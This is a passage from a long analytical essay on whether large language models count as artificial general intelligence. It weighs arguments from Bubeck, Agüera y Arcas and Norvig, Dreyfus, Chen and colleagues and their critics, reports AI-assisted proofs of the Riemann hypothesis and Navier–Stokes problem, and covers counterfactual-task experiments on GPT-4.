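Bubeck also emphasized that GPT-4 discovered nothing new, such as a proof that mathematicians had been unable to find. He wondered what people would make of a successor that proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, using concepts no human could understand. The limit he described in 2023 has at least become much weaker since Alpöge's proof with Claude, though that isn't quite the case he imagined, because a mathematician shared the work. WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) reports that the Microsoft team also conceded that GPT-4 couldn't do all human labor and had no inner desires.

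Marcus criticized the paper in Communications of the ACM. He thought the phrase about an early version of AGI could mean anything, and asked whether it might also apply to a calculator, to Siri or to Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. His more serious objection was that OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training data, so outside scientists couldn't test whether the model generalized to new cases. The computer scientist Ernie Davis had told him that OpenAI was also adding users' experiments to the training data, which would spoil even tests that people invented later. Bubeck said in the interview that his team didn't know exactly what data OpenAI had used either.

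Outsiders could still look for signs of contamination by comparing GPT-4's results on problems from before and after its training data ended in 2021. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts that it did exceptionally well on earlier programming problems and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier ones were in the data. This doesn't show that the mock interviews were contaminated too, but it makes them weaker evidence. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims", according to WIRED's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). That seems about right for early 2023. The demonstrations gave some support to the claim that GPT-4 was a partial general intelligence, but whether it was an early version of AGI depended on models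 that didn't exist yet.

### The argument that breadth arrived with language

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, makes the breadth claim without the qualifier "proto". It compares the models of 2023 with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People recognize ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it with sequences, loops and conditions.

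They argue that a system is narrow if engineers decide in advance which tasks it will do and train it for them. Training it for several tasks doesn't make it general, because it still can't go beyond the engineers' list. They conclude that because the language models of 2023 could perform tasks their designers had never envisioned, these models were general systems, though flawed ones that invented citations and made arithmetic mistakes.

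The essay lists five kinds of breadth: topics, tasks, modalities (such as text, images and sound), languages and "instructability". Most of these could belong to a large bundle of narrow systems. A search engine covers every topic, and a translation program can handle dozens of languages. Instructability is different because a user can describe a new task in the prompt, with or without examples, and the model will attempt it. One of the essay's prompts asks for "equiantonyms", which it defines as opposites with the same number of letters, such as *fast* and *slow*. If models can really learn this way, their range extends beyond the tasks in the training text to any task that somebody can describe.

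The range they claim is still limited. They say the models are competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided that the task can be posed and answered in natural language and performance can be measured. Frank Emmert-Streib (2024), in *Is ChatGPT the way toward artificial general intelligence*, regards a system whose whole environment is text as an "artificial special intelligence", with more restricted capabilities than AGI. But text is an unusually broad specialty, because people can write down contracts, proofs, computer programs and games of chess. His objection matters most to people who think AGI must include acting in the physical world.

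Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that passing a well-designed test should be enough to show general intelligence. They therefore disagree with critics who insist that a general intelligence must be built in a particular way, such as with explicit symbols and rules of logic. Other critics predict that neural networks won't be able to pass such a test, and a network that passes proves them wrong. This argument depends on having good tests, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that better ones were needed, noting that models could pass law and medical exams without being fully qualified lawyers or doctors.

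In 2026, Musser reports, Agüera y Arcas argued that language in particular is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains broader abilities. The phrase resembles a term in computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would yield a method for solving every problem in the class. Perfect text prediction might be complete in this sense, because it would require the right answer to any problem that could appear in writing. But real models predict imperfectly and can reach a low loss by using shortcuts, so experiments are needed to determine how much general ability comes with an imperfect mastery of language.

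Human beings look like a counterexample, because some people with brain damage can no longer understand or speak words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language is a distinct faculty in people, whereas LLMs have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. As a result, he says, what a user can ask a model to do becomes "open-ended". Models can also use other software for tasks they do poorly.

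The objection doesn't quite refute his claim. These people show that reasoning can survive the loss of language, so general intelligence doesn't always need language. But his claim is that mastering language brings reasoning with it, and people who spoke fluently but couldn't reason would be a more direct counterexample. Still, the two abilities are separable in humans, the one kind of general intelligence everyone accepts, which is a good reason not to infer reasoning from a machine's fluency alone. His reply depends on how the networks work inside, and Musser's article describes no experiment that supports it. The point about other software concerns the system around the model, so it can't show what language alone provides.

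### Whether the first steps lead to AGI

Even if the models of 2023 were broad, they might not lead to AGI in a stronger sense. The classic objection to the precursor claim dates from the 1960s, when two AI researchers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Hubert Dreyfus (1965) answered in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon.

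The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus looked at four fields: game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found that researchers usually had early success with simple tasks or low-quality work and then got stuck. Chess programs soon played legal games, for instance, but a ten-year-old novice beat a much-praised one in 1960. Dreyfus asked whether the field was on a continuum, where each advance is merely harder than the last, or faced a discontinuity, like a man trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree.

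*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the mistake of treating progress on a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence. Mitchell calls this the "first-step fallacy", a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Her examples include Deep Blue, which people hailed as the first step of an AI revolution, and GPT-3, which people could describe as a step toward general intelligence. Marcus made a similar point about deep learning in The New Yorker in 2012, writing that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon.

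The objection shows that improvement doesn't prove you are on the right route, but it can't prove that you are on the wrong one. Dreyfus had separate arguments for his stronger view that significant progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". That view looks wrong now that ordinary digital computers can translate and hold conversations. But he was right to doubt the programs of his day, which followed procedures that people had written. LLMs come from work on neural networks that learn from data, so anyone in 1965 who took the chess and translation programs for early versions of today's models would have been mistaken.

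The evidence for the precursor claim has grown stronger since 2023. GPT-5 outscored GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and GPT-5 improved on three of them, so a zero in one model was a poor guide to what its successors could do. Dreyfus's objection still has force for the fourth, long-term memory storage, which stayed at zero. If AGI needs that kind of memory, gains in other abilities don't show that more of the same training will produce it.

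Joscha Bach, a researcher who worked on AGI before the companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people while having read far less. Higher scores don't resolve his objection, which is about how much a model needs in order to learn.

According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Marcus published a set of easy problems in January 2020 that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 could solve most of them two years later. He then wrote 15 new problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 could solve most of those after another year. The models may have recalled some of the answers, since published problems can end up in training data. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that a current failure is a permanent limit.

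It's less clear whether the later models still count as the same kind of system. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that pure scaling, which means building larger models with more data and computing power, had failed to produce AGI. The recent gains in mathematics came with a new kind of training, reinforcement learning for reasoning, but developers added it to pre-trained language models rather than starting again from a different design. Astra therefore seems to descend from GPT-4 in a way that no LLM descends from a 1960s chess program. This supports the precursor claim, but it doesn't show how far this line of models can advance.

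Pei Wang, who helped organize AGI research as a field in the 2000s, gives a more specific reason for doubt in *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?* Wang distinguishes a general-purpose technology from a general-purpose system. Engineers can use deep learning to build a Go player, an image classifier or a translator, but each of those programs is still specialized. This is a useful warning, but it applies less clearly to LLMs, because a single model does many tasks.

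Wang's main claim is that ChatGPT "does not solve problems, but summarizes people's solutions to problems". His evidence comes from logic, where if A is B and B is C, then A is C, whatever the letters stand for. ChatGPT reasoned well in many examples but was confused in others, and the difference often matched how much training data it had on the subject. Wang inferred that it was imitating the way people talk when they reason. He also expected such a system to be of little use for problems that go beyond what people already agree on.

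That last expectation has not held up well. There was no existing solution to the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to summarize, or to the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI's internal model to summarize. Wang also wrote before models were trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which goes beyond imitation. But his test from logic is still a good one, because a model that helps to prove a new theorem could reason worse about subjects that were rare in its training data.

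### Jagged intelligence

The remaining failures often differ from a beginner's. Bubeck said that GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems but also make elementary school mistakes when adding two numbers. Researchers call this pattern jagged intelligence, which the Yale Review describes as excelling at certain problems while failing surprisingly at similar ones. In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers this a fundamental problem and says that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

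The partial claim describes a model with uneven abilities, such as strong mathematics but no long-term memory. Jaggedness also includes gaps within a single ability. If a model solves a word problem but fails when someone adds an irrelevant detail, it is harder to say that the model has that ability at a human level.

Jagged performance also counts against the simplest form of the breadth claim. A system with full breadth at a low level should manage easy tasks and fail hard ones, but a jagged system sometimes fails easy tasks and manages hard ones. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats this as a puzzle for defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems, since people are unlikely to do better on complex problems than on simple ones.

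A defender of the breadth claim can reply that "easy" and "hard" mean easy and hard for people. Mitchell discusses the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines can play checkers at an adult level far more easily than they can match a one-year-old's perception and movement. Moravec thought perception feels easy to us only because it had so long to evolve. If the tasks were ranked by their difficulty for a language model, its abilities might look much more even. But this reply explains less well why a model gets a question right in one wording and wrong in another that means the same thing.

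Krakauer found a strong general factor, meaning that models that did well on one of his benchmarks tended to do well on the others. This is compatible with jaggedness, because a benchmark score averages over many questions and so can rank models consistently even if nobody can predict which questions a given model will miss.

The precursor claim depends most on whether the gaps shrink as models improve. The Yale Review maintains that the puzzling failures haven't gone away, but they could still be getting rarer, and people make careless mistakes too. If the failures stayed just as common while benchmark scores rose, that would suggest the kind of discontinuity Dreyfus had in mind.

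## The argument from behaviour to general intelligence

People forget things, make careless mistakes and believe things that aren't true, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Four researchers at the University of California San Diego think language models deserve the same allowance. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer the question in their title with a yes. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Their argument comes down to four premises:

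1. People attribute general intelligence to one another on the basis of behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. The same standard should apply to machines.
3. Current language models meet that standard.
4. General intelligence is the best explanation of their behaviour.

If all four are true, we should conclude that current language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues defend the first two premises openly, in passages that appear in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. They are less explicit about the fourth premise, but they need it if they are inferring intelligence from behaviour, because the inference fails when something else explains the behaviour equally well. They could avoid it by relying on the definition they start from, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do",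 which makes performance the same thing as general intelligence, so no inference is needed. It matters which version they are defending, because an objection can defeat the definition without defeating the inference.

To meet the standard, a system needs breadth and depth. Erika Johnson, in the university's article on the commentary, describes breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth as strong performance in them. Chen and colleagues don't require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike design. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think clear cases on either side, such as people and pocket calculators, are enough to make the standard usable.

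*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, questions whether general intelligence is a single thing. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so a model might have it in one sense and lack it in another. This is a bigger problem for the fourth premise than for the definition, because if general intelligence is only a collection of abilities, it can't explain why a model has them.

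### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding tiers. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 they claimed the best models had reached the first two tiers.

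In the best-known Turing-test result, from March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the experiment with undergraduates and paid online participants. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine half the time, so judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person much more often than chance would predict.

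The result depended heavily on instructions. Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that character, judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 21% of the time and Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, 23% of the time. GPT-4o can do vastly more than Eliza, so a test that can't separate them is a poor measure of general ability. It measures how well a machine imitates casual human chat for five minutes. A model that instantly solved a hard equation would probably do worse, because judges would recognise it as a machine.

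In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their reply to the commentary, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus make a similar complaint about the Turing test. They mention Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. But the lowest tier requires only adequate conversation, and by 2026 few people who had used a chatbot would deny that it was capable of that.

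The evidence for the expert tier is harder to dismiss. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Astra's later FrontierMath score is a much stronger result. Practical reasoning has no equally clear test, but Astra's low score on AutomationBench suggests that it is much worse at long office workflows than at mathematics.

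Chen and colleagues correctly point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. We don't require a teenager to win an olympiad medal, for example. But we can infer a lot about a person's other abilities from one good performance. Someone who can discuss a novel sensibly can almost certainly remember the next day that the discussion took place. GPT-4 passed a mock job interview but couldn't remember the next day that it had taken place. We therefore have to test a model separately for abilities that we can safely take for granted in a person. This means the third premise needs more evidence than the comparison with people suggests, even if the standard is the same.

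### The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs

Two mathematical results from late 2026 bear on the superhuman tier. Models don't have to reach this tier to qualify as generally intelligent, because hardly any people reach it. The results matter mainly for the fourth premise, because they rule out one rival explanation, that the models were recalling published answers.

Of the two, outsiders have checked the Riemann proof more thoroughly. The danger with a proof written in Lean is that the code may be valid but prove something slightly different from the intended theorem. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, looked for this and other faults, and announced on 21 November that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

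- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled Levent Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, some of them from third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland at MIT separately checked all 175,187 modules of the code. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge hadn't added an unproved assumption. The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all L-functions.

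Mathematicians have verified the proof much more thoroughly than they understand it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing a guide, and in his 265-page draft of 22 November he acknowledges that a central part of the reasoning hasn't been fully explained in words, according to Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026). Three days later, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with an AI agent, published a version that is about 76,000 lines in compact form. The original had 17 million lines, so its length didn't show how deep the proof was. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge had admitted the code was "full of garbage".

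By early December no journal had published a complete account that people could read. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance before it considers awarding its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", and the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the money.

The Lean checks can't show how much of the proof was Claude's work. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute* (2026), and his announcement didn't say which one. He says he steered the project toward a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann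 Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him saying Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a newspaper report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

Alpöge works for Anthropic, which went public the same week, so he has an interest in how Claude's contribution is seen. His account is still believable, because mathematicians don't usually gain by admitting that they haven't mastered their own proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released one he didn't fully understand.

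On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Conrad's former doctoral student Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. It takes a completely different approach, and Conrad considered it credible and without major gaps. If it holds up, one person can prove the hypothesis without AI, and what Claude and Alpöge did was not superhuman, except perhaps in its speed.

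The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to assess from outside, because an internal OpenAI model produced it and OpenAI relied on its own Astra to verify it. *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, says that OpenAI formulated the results fully in Lean. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem, building on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called OpenAI's speed remarkable but objected that mathematicians in general have no access to the model. Anyone with the Lean code can check whether the proof is valid, but without the model they can't find out how many attempts it needed or how much help it had from the people running it.

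When models earlier solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that a problem can stay open because it is obscure rather than deep. They also cited Terence Tao's view that the solutions mostly came from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques. The first objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which is not obscure. The second might, because early reviewers say that the proof draws on many known results and carries methods from another famous problem, the Weil conjectures, over to the integers. But much of the best human mathematics also carries a method from one area into another, so critics who count recombination against a model need to say what people do differently.

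Neither proof adds much evidence of breadth. According to Infobae, Yann LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that progress in fields where a computer can evaluate the answer does not transfer to tasks that need experiments in the real world. He may be wrong, but another proof would not refute him, because mathematics is one of those fields.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass Turing's test without thinking. Its programmers list every possible conversation up to a certain length in which one side's contributions are sensible. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the whole exchange so far and sends the next line. Block thought such a machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

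The philosopher Tim Maudlin used this example against Chen and colleagues in the discussion on Daily Nous. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could do any task that consists of typed inputs and outputs, so intelligence can't be the ability to do those tasks.

No one could build the table. Suppose the judge types 200 words over the whole conversation and has ten plausible choices for each. The table would then need replies for $10^{200}$ different conversations, while the visible universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin replies that this is irrelevant, because the example only has to show that good behaviour without intelligence is possible in principle.

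This objection to the definition seems right, because if the table isn't intelligent, "can do almost all cognitive tasks" leaves something out. But a small change may be enough to fix it. Chen and colleagues could add that the system must produce its answers without having stored them all in advance, and language models would still qualify. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, which is far too small to hold the table, so it must work out most of its replies in some other way.

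The lookup table is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour. We can rule it out as an explanation of ChatGPT's behaviour, as we can for a stranger's, because the table would have to be larger than the universe. Maudlin says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being that large, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. A more serious rival explanation is that models combine partial recall with shortcuts that work on familiar problems. Experiments with altered problems can test this.

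### Knowing how a system was made

Maudlin's other objection, to the second premise, is stronger. He says that when we judge another person to be intelligent, we rely on her behaviour and also on our knowledge that she is a human being with a normal brain, and perhaps that she has no phone to consult. He compares this with recognizing fruit in a grocery store. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be enough if you knew that many people had spent a long time making things that only look like fruit.

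Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the point more exact. Let $G$ be the claim that a system has general intelligence and $B$ the behaviour we observe:

$$\frac{P(G \mid B)}{P(\neg G \mid B)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)} \times \frac{P(B \mid G)}{P(B \mid \neg G)} .$$

The odds of general intelligence after seeing the behaviour equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio: how likely the behaviour is with general intelligence, divided by how likely it is without. In an invented example, the odds for a human stranger are perhaps 1,000 to 1 in favour before she speaks, so a pleasant chat hardly matters. For a language model, a doubter might start at 1 to 10. Developers trained the model on a huge amount of human conversation, so it might well chat pleasantly with or without general intelligence. If the chat is only twice as likely with general intelligence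 as without it, the odds rise to 1 to 5. If the model produced a new proof, and that was 100 times as likely with general intelligence as without it, the same starting odds would rise to 10 to 1.

Treating people and machines fairly therefore means applying the same rule to both, though that rule can give different verdicts on the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues are right that we shouldn't hold machines to a higher standard out of prejudice, but it isn't prejudice to consider how a system came to behave as it does.

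The same reasoning also counts against Maudlin's firmest conclusion. In reply to another commenter, he said that output alone, however good, could never persuade him that a very different kind of system was intelligent. That doesn't follow from his point about evidence. The look-up table shows that no performance makes intelligence certain, but strong enough evidence can still make it very probable, even if it seemed unlikely at first.

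*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the makers' intentions also matter. Engineers have optimized language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so Salvaggio considers it circular to accept such text as proof of thought. This objection is persuasive for conversation, since developers train models on people's ratings of their replies, and a reply can earn a high rating by sounding wise. It is much less persuasive for a Lean proof, because a proof checker verifies the logic regardless of style. Salvaggio concedes something similar about programming, where code either runs or doesn't. His objection therefore weakens the Turing-test tier far more than the mathematical part of the expert tier.

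In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) draws a broader conclusion from the fact that engineers built these systems. Vannacci says that an LLM's operating principle, statistical optimization of next-token prediction, already explains what it does, whereas we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation of human behaviour. If so, we don't need intelligence to explain what an LLM does, and the fourth premise is false.

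Next-token prediction explains less than Vannacci suggests. It describes what developers trained the model to do and explains why its output arrives one token at a time, but not why a particular model gets one hard problem right and another wrong. To explain that, we would need to know what the training put into the weights. Vannacci grants that the model's internal complexity makes its steps hard to retrace, and Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

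Vannacci would accept that a system is AGI only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour. No physical system seems able to pass this test once scientists understand the system completely. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained every human action in terms of nerve cells. A description of a whole system can be true even when its parts fully explain what it does. For example, a computer can be playing chess even though its transistors account for every move.

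### Similar answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't think the mechanism settles the matter by itself. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so a match in behaviour doesn't show a match in ability. One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons also succeeded with pictures they had never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about people.

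Their more recent example compares how people and language models judge news sources. The models often reached the same verdict as the human evaluators but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement and explain why, whereas the models tended to give confident verdicts, even when the material included an explicit warning that it was uncertain.

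This is a real weakness in the models, but it doesn't quite show what Quattrociocchi and colleagues want it to show, because overconfidence is itself behaviour. The people and the models looked alike when the researchers compared only final verdicts, and differed when they compared confidence and reasons as well. The pigeon case is similar, because a different task could expose the pigeons' limits. Both examples are good reasons to use more varied tests, which Chen and colleagues could accept without giving up their first premise.

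A model that works differently from the human brain may also still be intelligent. Chen and colleagues regard the brain as only one possible design for a mind. A model's process counts against it only if that process fails where a general intelligence would succeed, and the failure should then show up on some task.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse the commentary of lowering the standard for AGI. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that recent writers have replaced this with success on benchmarks. They are partly right, since early writers on AGI did stress novelty and transfer. But Legg and Hutter's definition, one of the original standards they cite, scores an agent only on what it does in each environment. Block's machine would therefore get the same score as a thinking agent that gave the same replies. The definition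 requires a wider range of behaviour than a set of benchmarks can cover, but it doesn't require that a particular process produce that behaviour.

They also cite economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence because it is a forecast, and because the economic effect of a new technology depends on price, regulation and how quickly firms reorganize, as well as on what the technology can do. Their remark that models depend on people to set tasks and check results is more relevant, and the Riemann proof partly supports it, since Alpöge chose the direction.

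### Bodies and the Oracle of Delphi

Chen and colleagues also answer objections to the third premise. For example, they answer the objection that models need far more data than a child does by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Their most disputed replies concern bodies and agency.

Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this requirement a bias in favor of humans, applied only to AI. They say we would consider an alien who spoke to us by radio intelligent, or a brain kept alive in a vat. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it.

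Daniel Story noticed that this reply doesn't fit their definition. They define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but then call it anthropocentric to include tasks that involve movement. If controlling a body is one of the core human cognitive abilities, the alien on the radio may be very intelligent but isn't an AGI in their sense. Story is right that this is inconsistent, but they can easily fix it by saying that motor control isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for a few exceptions. Hawking is then an example that supports their conclusion, as is anyone else who thinks normally but can't move.

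Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, suggested that general intelligence may require a system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, and that a body is just the usual way to get feedback. Hawking's case doesn't answer this version of the objection, because he had a body and plenty of feedback, and he had been able to move normally while growing up. His case shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that a mind could develop or exercise it with no contact with the world. This version no longer rules out every language model, though, because a model that runs code and reads the error messages is also getting feedback. We can test how well models adapt to such feedback.

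The alien example has a different weakness. Maudlin would also be inclined to credit the alien with general intelligence, but because it presumably evolved somewhat as we did. Engineers built the LLM, so someone who shares his view can accept everything Chen and colleagues say about aliens and still refuse to extend it to ChatGPT.

Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They concede that present models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to give them a task. Their example of intelligence without autonomy is the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately, but only when asked. They say autonomy matters for moral responsibility, and that people confuse it with intelligence because humans have both.

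This is a good reply to the demand that a system must set its own goals. If an employee never takes the initiative but does excellent work on whatever she is given, no one would doubt her general intelligence. But Conner asks for more than initiative. He suggests that a general intelligence must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals when a situation changes, and pursue them adaptively. Suppose the employee is organizing a conference and the venue burns down. She has to notice that the old plan is useless, choose a new goal, and work toward it for weeks. This is a cognitive ability even if somebody else assigned the task, and a system that only answers questions never has to demonstrate it.

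The Oracle is also an awkward example for Chen and colleagues because it resembles Block's machine. Both give accurate answers when asked and do nothing otherwise. Yet Chen and colleagues expect us to find the Oracle obviously intelligent, while Block expects us to find his machine obviously unintelligent. The only difference is that we imagine the Oracle understanding the questions, whereas we know the machine just looks up the answers. So our reaction to the Oracle can't show that accurate answers are enough for intelligence. At most it shows that a system that already understands doesn't need goals of its own to count as intelligent.

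## Failures on altered and combined problems

Changing exam questions slightly will expose a student who has memorised the answers. Researchers test language models the same way. They alter a problem that a model solves easily, so that recall or a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer while the reasoning stays about as hard. Critics of the claim that LLMs are AGI rely heavily on these experiments. Most of the famous ones tested models that are now two or three years old, so it matters how newer models do on the same problems.

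### Generalising within and beyond the training data

A model generalises when it succeeds on examples it didn't see in training. Suppose a developer trains a small network on random sums of two three-digit numbers. If 418 + 277 wasn't in the training set and the network gets it right, it has generalised within its training distribution, because that sum is of the same kind as the others. A sum of two ten-digit numbers is out-of-distribution because it differs systematically from everything in the training set, even though the method of adding and carrying is the same.

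Outsiders can't draw this line exactly for a commercial LLM without seeing its training data, so researchers usually compare a common version of a task with a rare one.

Compositional generalisation means solving a new combination of parts that were learned separately. For example, a child who knows what a father is can work out who someone's grandfather is. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a prompt about three families, each with a grandfather, father and son. In one of them, John is the father of Paul, and Paul is the father of Ben. When asked for John's grandson, the model gave Ben a probability of 0.33 and the grandsons in the other families 0.32 and 0.31, which is hardly better than guessing among the three. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, argue that larger models don't acquire this ability automatically,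 and that it depends largely on whether the training data cover enough of the possible combinations.

Test contamination happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. This probably happened with the older programming problems that GPT-4 solved well. Changing the numbers or rules in an old question makes it useful for testing again, at least until someone publishes the altered version.

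### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and Google's PaLM 2 on 11 tasks. For each task, they changed a condition under which people normally do it, such as counting in tens. An ordinary test supplies new inputs but keeps these conditions the same. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a model with a general method for addition should add about as well in another number base.

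A model that falls back on ordinary addition will answer 85 when asked for 48 + 37 in base 9, but the correct answer is 86. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and the left-hand digit counts nines. The units column adds up to fifteen, which is one nine with six left over, so the units digit is 6 and the 1 is carried. The nines column is then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. In base 10, the two numbers are $4 \times 9 + 8 = 44$ and $3 \times 9 + 7 = 34$, and their sum is 78, which is $8 \times 9 + 6$.

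GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. With step-by-step prompting, it also did worse on altered versions of other tasks.

| Task | Change | GPT-4, usual version | GPT-4, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
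| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Locating objects from compass directions | Directions rotated by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Rule for the number of symbols inverted | 100% | 61.0% |

The chess figure is close to what guessing would give, because half the openings were legal. GPT-4 hadn't simply misread the instructions, because it did well when Wu and colleagues asked an easier question about each altered rule. It gave the right starting squares for the knights and bishops every time, and it gave the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time.

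Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' skill being partly tied to conditions that are common in the training text. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, although 9 is closer to 10. But it wasn't only reciting, since guessing would not get 38.6% of base-9 sums right, and its accuracy rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. The researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

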